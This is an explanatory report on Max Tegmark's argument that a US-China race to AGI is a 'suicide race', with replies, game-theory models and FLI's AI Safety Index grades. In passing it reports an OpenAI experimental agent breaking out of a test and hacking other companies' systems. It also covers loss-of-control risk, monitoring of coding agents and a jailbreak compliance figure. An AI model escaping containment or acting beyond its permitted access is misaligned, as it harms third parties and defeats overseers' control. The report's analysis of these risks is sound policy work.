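# Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute and the argument that a US-China AGI race is a "suicide race"

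## Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute and the strategy of beating China to AGI

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the author of *Life 3.0*. He is a co-founder and the president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Since 2023 he has argued that the United States and China have nothing to gain by racing to human-level AI, because whichever country builds it first will lose control of it. He calls this a "suicide race". His opponents hold that democracies must reach powerful AI before China does, a view with strong support in the White House and in parts of the AI industry.

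FLI began in 2014. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, according to the notice under Tegmark's *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). Elon Musk funded its first research grants with a $10 million gift in 2015. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it digital coins then worth about $665 million in 2021. Tegmark also runs a research group at MIT that has worked on AI safety since 2017. He says on the Future of Life Institute's page *Max Tegmark* that the group aims to replace today's opaque neural networks with systems whose workings people can understand, and that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial.

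FLI became widely known in March 2023, when Tegmark organised an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the companies carried on. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and that executives could not halt because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

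### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), as Tegmark uses the term, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He takes the definition from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Tegmark said in a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, that AGI does not yet exist by this standard. A paper he had co-written put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, a model now more than a year old, at 57%. *Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially every task.

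*Recursive self-improvement* is AI building its own more capable successors with little or no human work. Tegmark gives the example of someone pressing a button to start a version of ChatGPT and coming back to find that it has made the next version. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would also design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark expects this process to take AI from AGI to superintelligence, possibly fast.

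*Alignment* means giving an AI system goals that match what people want, and keeping them matched as it grows more capable. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. In principle, an aligned system would not need to be controlled. Researchers have pursued both alignment and control, but Tegmark thinks neither will be ready in time.

### Where the phrase comes from

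Tegmark was using the phrase "suicide race" within weeks of the open letter. In April 2023 he argued for halting AI development in a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. One reader, commenting on Madhav's *Summary* of the interview on an effective altruism forum, picked out the line "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race" as a good answer to people who say America must push ahead or fall behind China.

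Later that month Tegmark made the point in an essay for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He compared superintelligence to an approaching asteroid and went through the reasons people give for ignoring it, one of which he headed "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". He wrote that the loudest objection he heard to a pause was "But China!", and he found it odd that anyone would fear losing control to Chinese minds more than to alien digital ones. He called the contest "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'".

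In October 2024, Tegmark (2024) explained the phrase more fully in *The Hopium Wars*. He defined a suicide race as one in which both sides face disaster if either reaches the end, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. "Hopium" is slang for hope that works like a drug, and he meant the hope that somebody could control AGI once they had it. He took his moral, that the only winning move is not to play, from the military computer in the film *WarGames*.

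He repeated this to larger audiences over the following month. He told a technology conference in Lisbon that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control", but also predicted that Washington and Beijing would step in with safety standards (Web Summit, *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, 2024). He also said that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build a machine that takes away all its power (Nextgov, *'Team Human' vs. AI*, 2024).

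In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Tegmark's reply on 20 November was unusually harsh. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, and said it seemed to have consulted few AI experts. He argued that any system better than humans at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself too fast for anyone to manage. He wanted the United States to build what he calls tool AI instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals.

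### The entente strategy

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* chiefly against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had just published a long essay on the benefits of AI, part of which described a strategy he called an "entente", and Tegmark quotes that passage at length. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up its systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting lead to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI for every country that joined. As more countries joined, the rest would become isolated, until even the worst of them preferred to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed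 and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

The plan rests on a fear about who ends up in charge. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do this work instead. For this reason, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) names a Chinese lead in AI as one of the greatest threats to a good outcome, and it cites the surveillance of Xinjiang as an early case. Amodei goes further in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), writing that AI may make repression permanent. Anyone who believes that has reason to treat losing to an authoritarian state as an irreversible disaster, comparable to the one Tegmark fears.

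The other fear is about military power. Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic gives a present-day example, its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure.

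Amodei says he is very worried about safety, but rather than calling for a slower race, he argues that a wide lead makes caution possible. Anthropic argues that when Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful if they led. Only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. US government testers found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports talks with China on safety and thinks they would go best from a position of strength.

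Amodei had made much the same case in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. Opponents of AI safety laws argue that if America slows down, China will jump ahead. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct" and saw a secure lead as the only way to have both the laws and security.

The strategy also works only if the lead can be won, and its supporters rely on chips to win it. Anthropic cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By Anthropic's account, American models were only "several months" ahead in May 2026 because Chinese developers had found ways around the export controls and had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Closing both routes could give the democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects a lead in chips to reinforce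 itself, since more computing power allows more experiments and AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Tegmark dreads that process, but the plan counts it as part of the advantage. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, whereas the company expects the contest to continue.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies' systems. Asked about tighter rules, President Trump said he was looking at controls but did not want America to come second to China. "Whoever wins with AI is going to win", he said. Democracy Now! played the clip to Tegmark, who replied that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose "and take the rest of the world with them".

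### Has Amodei changed his mind?

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has changed his position on the speed of AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reported that his January 2026 essay still asked democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By June he wanted binding rules under which independent experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block any that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic said the same month that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

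The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two years earlier, the entente had included "scaling quickly". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had both responded favourably, but thought the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposed the plan and backed Trump, who had been repeating on social media that whoever wins AI wins.

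Amodei has moved much less on China. In his September essay he also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He still held that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, a claim that Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, called "more asserted than demonstrated". In December he said he would back a full pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He called the chances of such a deal "very low" but added that "we should try" (quoted in International Business Times, 2026, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*).

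Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had not obviously slowed either. In early November one group found that it was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That same month Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

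### Two camps

Amodei and Tegmark are both seen as worried about AI safety, which can confuse outsiders. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, tried to clear this up by dividing the community into two camps. One would "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so they conclude that their own company or country should build it first. The other camp opposes any race to superintelligence because its members expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

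Tegmark thought two public statements showed the difference between the camps. In 2023 people from both, including Amodei and Altman, signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. In 2025 FLI organised another, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public wants it. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. He added that those who would race tend to prefer voluntary commitments, while those who would not tend to prefer binding standards. Amodei's 2026 proposals do not fit that pattern, since he wants both binding rules and a lead over China.

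Some readers of the essay, which appeared on the forum LessWrong, felt they belonged to neither camp. One wanted to try for global coordination while investing in safety in case coordination failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Tegmark had written in 2023 that "no player can pause alone". Another reader, who works at OpenAI, refused to sign because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and expected a ban to drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark thought experts and legislators could settle the definitions once there was political will for a ban.

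## Why Tegmark says nobody can win the race, and the replies

Tegmark argues, most fully in *The Hopium Wars*, that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it. If the United States races to build it, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to get ahead. An uncontrolled AGI would then overthrow every government, including that of the country that built it. He concludes that each government should stop its own companies from building one.

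This argument holds whether AGI is two years away or twenty, as long as it comes before the means to control it. Tegmark told one reader that it was a mistake to think China or America would hold back only because of a treaty, since each would do so to avoid losing power to a machine. Once both had acted at home, they would have reason to press everyone else to do the same.

Whether governments should accept this depends on how likely loss of control is, how much a race adds to that risk, and how bad it would be if the other side won.

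### A worked example

The following numbers are this report's own illustration, not anyone's estimates. Suppose a country scores +10 if it wins the race with its AI under control, −50 if its rival does, −100 if anyone loses control, and 0 if nobody builds AGI. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning.

Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% if one country races and 60% if both do. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, which is worse than the 0 it gets by refraining. If its rival races, it can expect 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−100) = −60 by refraining. If it races too, a controlled outcome is worth −20 on average, halfway between +10 and −50, so it can expect 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × (−100) = −68. Refraining is therefore better whether or not the rival races. The table gives the same calculations for lower risks.

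| Chance of losing control (one racer, two racers) | Refrain, rival refrains | Race, rival refrains | Refrain, rival races | Race, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60% | 0 | −12 | −60 | −68 |
| 20%, 40% | 0 | −12 | −60 | −52 |
| 5%, 10% | 0 | 4.5 | −52.5 | −28 |

At 20% and 60%, Tegmark is right and neither country needs a treaty. At 20% and 40%, the countries face a trust dilemma, in which racing is best only if the rival races, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 5% and 10%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always best, yet both countries end up with −28 when they could have had 0.

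If loss of control is certain, a country whose rival races gets −100 whether or not it races too. It still has no reason to race, but holding back cannot save it. The rival must stop as well, and the country cannot bring that about just by acting in its own interest.

The −50 matters as much as the percentages. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control would replace it with −100. Racing would then be the better response to a rival that races, even at 20% and 60% (−78 against −100). One reader of Tegmark's essay suspected that this was the real disagreement, and that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism is much more likely than loss of control. Tegmark replied that it would still be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that both sides could carry on with powerful AI they do control and keep deterring each other as they do today.

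### When would a rational government race?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is a trust dilemma. They grant supporters of a race that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They argue that racing would be very dangerous under these assumptions. Rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the system.

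They add two dangers that would exist even if the AI stayed under human control. The first is that a superintelligence able to defeat China's nuclear deterrent would give China a reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. Good security would not help much, because China would be more tempted to attack if it could not keep up by stealing the work. The second is that whoever controlled such a system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so the United States might win the race but lose the democracy it was defending. In the worked example, this would make the +10 for winning too high.

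Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing makes sense. Suppose America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If America regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman's hope for cooperation therefore depends on each side believing that the other would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that cooperation is realistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks.

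*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model. It has a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect to lose by it, because they think letting the other side get there first would be worse. The phrase is close to Tegmark's, but the paper draws a different lesson, that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this region because they don't change the payoffs.

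*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad losing control would have to be for a selfish state to pause. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with FLI. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, while pausing carries no risk. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas make pausing worthwhile if losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, provided the rival pauses too. If the rival races, losing control has to be about 8.9 times as bad. Someone who thinks extinction is possible might accept either figure. The country that is behind, currently China, needs a stronger reason to pause than the leader does, because racing is its chance to catch up.

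The model makes pausing look better than a real moratorium would be, though, because a state that "pauses" in it goes on competing with full safety precautions. If evenly matched, that state keeps an 18% chance of beating a rival that races, which it would give up under a real moratorium. The authors say the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but is growing as experts, the public and governments become more worried. Most of their evidence for that trend dates from 2023 and 2024.

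### Can anyone control AGI?

Tegmark argues that those who want to build AGI should have to prove it is safe. He points out that a jet engine must fail less than once in a million hours, and that a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown must be below one in a million per year. He wants a figure of that kind for AGI before anyone builds it.

He thinks current methods are nowhere near providing one. Companies mostly train chatbots not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to be a language model combined with memory, software tools and other programs, and says research on aligning such hybrids has barely begun.

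In April 2026 Tegmark told a panel on Capitol Hill that he had decided to stop working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network reaches its answers by examining its internals. His MIT group had worked on it for years, and he had been the lead organiser of the field's first big conference. He called the decision painful, and said researchers were much closer to building things they could lose control over than to understanding them. He put the risk that unregulated AI ends civilisation at "a lot higher than 20%", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. His decision reflects his pessimism, but some proposals for controlling AI, such as monitoring everything it does, do not require people to understand its inner workings.

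Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the OpenAI agent's escape from its test in July 2026 had done no enormous harm, but he called it a "canary in the coal mine". Although the escape fell well short of a lasting loss of control, it weakens one reply to him. A reader had pointed out that people who trust containment might race to build AGI even if they thought it too dangerous to release, because they would want to study it in the laboratory before their enemies had it. That reasoning is harder to defend now that a system well short of AGI has escaped from a test.

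Several readers of *The Hopium Wars* said workable alignment plans exist. One plan would train a system on many artificial examples of human values before it became clever enough to fool the people checking it. Another would make an agent predict the likely results of any major action and compare them with its instructions and a written code of ethics. The reader who proposed the second plan would aim for an AI that follows instructions, which is easier than getting it to share all of humanity's values. That AI would then help align its successors. The methods are cheap, so the reader expected companies to adopt them anyway.

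Tegmark answered that the plan based on artificial examples contained "no theorems or proofs, or even quantitative risk bounds". Its author agreed, but thought proofs unnecessary and preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards. Another reader doubted that anyone could calculate a risk bound for AI, and compared doing so to giving your uncle an honesty score. Zeng Yi, a Beijing safety researcher who spoke on the same panel as Tegmark, said that a 100% safe AI may be mathematically impossible and that researchers should aim to make AI as safe as they can.

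Tegmark can reply that he is asking for a limit on the risk, not certainty, which jet engines don't offer either. He thinks a superhuman mind, unlike a jet engine, might look for weaknesses in its own safety system. His critics also concede quite a lot. The reader who proposed the instruction-following agent called the plan only the start of a safety case and said a sane world would ban such systems until people had tested the methods in closed environments, which is closer to Tegmark's position than to support for a race.

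The critics' best recent support comes from expert forecasts. Roussel and colleagues report that the median forecast for human extinction from AI is often around 5%, and they settle on 15% for catastrophes more broadly. In the worked example, racing alone is worthwhile if the risk of losing control is below about 9%. A government that put the risk at 5% might therefore race, while one that put it at 15% would not if its rival held back. These forecasts are opinions and vary widely. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who also spoke on the panel, put the risk above 50% if nobody acts.

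### Would China hold back?

Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the Chinese government "really likes to be in control" and will never tolerate a company building something that could overthrow it. He added that Beijing had already cracked down harder on its AI companies than Washington had. China requires labels on AI-generated content and had just restricted AI companions. Trump had said the opposite, that China "has virtually no controls".

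Tegmark is more accurate about China's AI rules. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, described them to the Capitol Hill panel. Instead of a single AI law, China has laws on personal data, data security and cybersecurity, temporary measures for generative AI that officials update as the technology changes, and voluntary commitments by companies. The government tries to act quickly and fix the gaps later, and it avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. Zeng, who sits on the same committee, added that ten ministries had jointly issued the rules on AI companions, partly to protect children. These measures show that Beijing is willing to restrain its companies, but none of them would stop a company from building AGI.

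Senator Bernie Sanders had convened the panel at the end of April, shortly before Trump went to Beijing. Both Chinese guests had signed FLI's 2025 statement against superintelligence. Zeng said it was "really dangerous" to carry on without scientific evidence of how to stay safe. Xue called the idea of a US-China race inaccurate and suggested that the two countries work together on safety standards and technical protocols. In response, Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up" to Chinese officials, a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A reader of Pekingnology made a better objection, that nobody had mentioned the danger of a political elite using AI to make its rule permanent. Fear that the Chinese government would do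 this is behind the entente strategy, and both guests advise that government.

Beijing was less receptive than its advisers. On 14 September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about American technology leaders' calls for a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). Yet the state-run Global Times published an article the same day under the line that no winner can escape AI risks (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Chinese state media will repeat part of Tegmark's argument when it can be used against Washington, while the government declines to slow down.

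### What the Trump-Xi talks produced

The two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. American officials wanted a dedicated round before Xi's visit in September and a joint working group with the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI became one item in a meeting about trade, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Sam Altman had been more hopeful, saying a deal would be "like a one-page document".

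The September summit in Washington ended without a binding agreement. Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about AI incidents (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi said AI should stay under human control. Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither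 side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

None of this limits the development of AGI in either country. Tegmark would say it does not need to, because self-interest at home should come first. But neither government has stopped its own companies. In 2024 he attributed this to leaders not yet understanding the payoffs, and he blamed a well-funded "disinformation campaign". He may be right, but this explanation makes his theory hard to test, because any government that races can be said not to have understood the payoffs. When another reader asked whether he would support an entente if China clearly refused to cooperate, he repeated that each country would abstain for its own sake. He did not say what America should do if China went ahead.

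### Secret projects and the Cold War

Another objection, raised by a reader, is that a government could regulate AI products while secretly building AGI for its military. The reader thought Tegmark's plan would then need either real international cooperation or a shared belief that AGI is uncontrollable, but people disagree about whether AGI can be controlled.

Katzke and Futerman think such a project would be hard to hide. Rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and inspectors could tell it apart from civilian AI. This is plausible while AGI needs enormous data centres. Another of Tegmark's readers expected costs to fall until, within about ten years, small private data centres and then home computers would be enough. Governments would then have to watch ever smaller machines, which the reader doubted they would or could do.

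Tegmark responds to the problem of distrust by pointing to the Cold War. He told the panel that Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other, and told Democracy Now! the same about Carter and Brezhnev. Both pairs still reached nuclear agreements because neither side wanted a nuclear war. The comparison shows that rivals can make deals without trust. But both governments knew what a nuclear weapon does, whereas many people in Washington still doubt that AGI would escape control. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thinks a pact could work without trust, but only if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side can be confident the other is constrained too.

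### Is there a finish line?

Some people think both Tegmark and his opponents are wrong to imagine a finish line. The writer Dan Wang doubts that the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, in a 2025 letter on China quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He thinks Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years, and would probably follow soon after an American success, as other countries followed America in building the atomic bomb. Wang would rather talk about winning "the AI future", which for America means building more power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI well.

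The Lowy Institute article says that getting the atomic bomb first would have mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. So the value of winning the AI race depends on how powerful AI becomes and on whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival.

If Wang is right, the case for racing is much weaker, because a government that expects to catch up has little reason to gamble on being first. If a rival's victory counts as −5 instead of −50 in the worked example, refraining becomes best at 20% and 40% whatever the rival does (0 against −12 if the rival refrains, and −24 against −38.5 if it races).

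But Wang assumes that people will go on deciding what to use AI for, and Tegmark's concern is an AGI beyond anyone's control, which would take that decision away from them. Close followers could increase that danger, because each new developer is another chance to lose control. Wang's doubts that a lead would last also depend on progress staying gradual enough for others to follow. Krueger told the panel that the leading companies were already using AI to write almost all of their code and were trying to automate the research itself. If they succeed, a small lead could become a large one very quickly.

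## What FLI's safety grades show about AI companies

Tegmark's argument assumes that developers in a race cut corners on safety. FLI has been collecting evidence on this since December 2024, when it published the first AI Safety Index, a report card on the leading AI companies. The fourth and latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and gave none of the nine companies it covers a grade above C+.

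### How FLI makes the index

FLI's staff compile evidence on each company, mostly from public sources such as research papers, test results, news reports and the documents that companies publish with their models. They also send each company a survey about things it may not have disclosed, such as its protections for whistleblowers. They stopped collecting evidence for the latest grades on 3 June 2026, so the escape of OpenAI's agent, which came to light in July, did not affect them.

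The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment: how well the company tests its current models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders can test them too.
- Current Harms: how its models do on standard safety tests, and its record on incidents, privacy and military work.
- Safety Frameworks: its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them.
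- Existential Safety: its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability: its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing: its openness about its models and their risks, and its stance on regulation.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies. Each expert grades only the domains in their own field and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The grades follow the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point. FLI averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. It rounds down when converting the result to a letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

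The first edition was the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Two more followed in July 2025 and December 2025.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
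| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in this table mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, which took it just below the cut-off. If five experts grade a domain, one of them marking a company a full letter lower is enough to reduce its overall score by 0.03. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

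The editions also measured different things. The first had 42 indicators, and the later ones had 33, 35 and 37. The panel has had six to eight members, and only four people have served on it every time. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, though its safety practices probably didn't change that much. The most stable result is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition, with Anthropic always first.

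### The existential safety grades

Existential Safety is the domain closest to Tegmark's concern, and the companies do worst in it. In the full July 2026 report, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. FLI wrote in its summary that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but makes the results sound better than they are. The best grade was also a D+ in December 2024, and a D in both 2025 editions.

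The experts look at whether a company has a strategy for controlling AGI, how it monitors the models it uses internally, what safety research it publishes and how much it helps outside researchers. They found no explicit strategy at any of the top three companies, which scored higher because of their research and support for outsiders. OpenAI, for example, uses an AI model to check the actions and written reasoning of its internal coding agents, and has given $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research. One expert called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the industry's reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention".

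FLI also checked whether any of the nine companies had set a numerical limit on the risk of losing control, as Tegmark wants, and found none that had. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on every panel, said in the December 2025 edition that he was looking for proof that companies could reduce the risk to one in a hundred million per year. Instead, he said, they admit that it could be one in ten or even one in three.

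These low grades partly reflect the state of the science. Under FLI's criteria, companies should ideally have plans that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. Nobody has such a plan, so a company could work hard on safety and still get a poor grade. The standard is reasonable for companies that expect to build AGI within a few years, as several of these do, but someone who thinks AGI is decades away would find it too harsh.

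### The weakened pledges to pause

A safety framework usually consists of "if-then" rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Five of the nine companies in the index have one.

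Several companies also said in their early frameworks that they would stop if the safeguards were not ready. FLI found that four of them have since weakened that pledge.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Latest version FLI reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
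| OpenAI | Release only models with a risk of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development of the most dangerous models until it has specified safeguards, but possibly relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No commitment to a hold |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" risk level, and do not release at the "high" level | Continue at both levels with measures to reduce the risk |

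Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons for the change when it rewrote its policy in February. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Anthropic also thought no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible".

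Williams and Freund think competition was the main reason. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less responsible rivals would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could force it to pause.

OpenAI also considers the risk that other companies' systems already pose when it decides how much protection its own models need. It says it would relax its requirements only if this did not increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. FLI gives no explanation from Google DeepMind or Meta.

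People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. Anthropic has kept all its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

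According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nevertheless saw a broken promise, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still believe the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have caused a scandal, while a report admitting that the risk is high will attract much less attention.

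### Does racing erode safety?

The pledges are the best evidence in the index for Tegmark's claim. Two companies have said in writing that they may take fewer precautions if their competitors do, so they are in a trust dilemma of their own.

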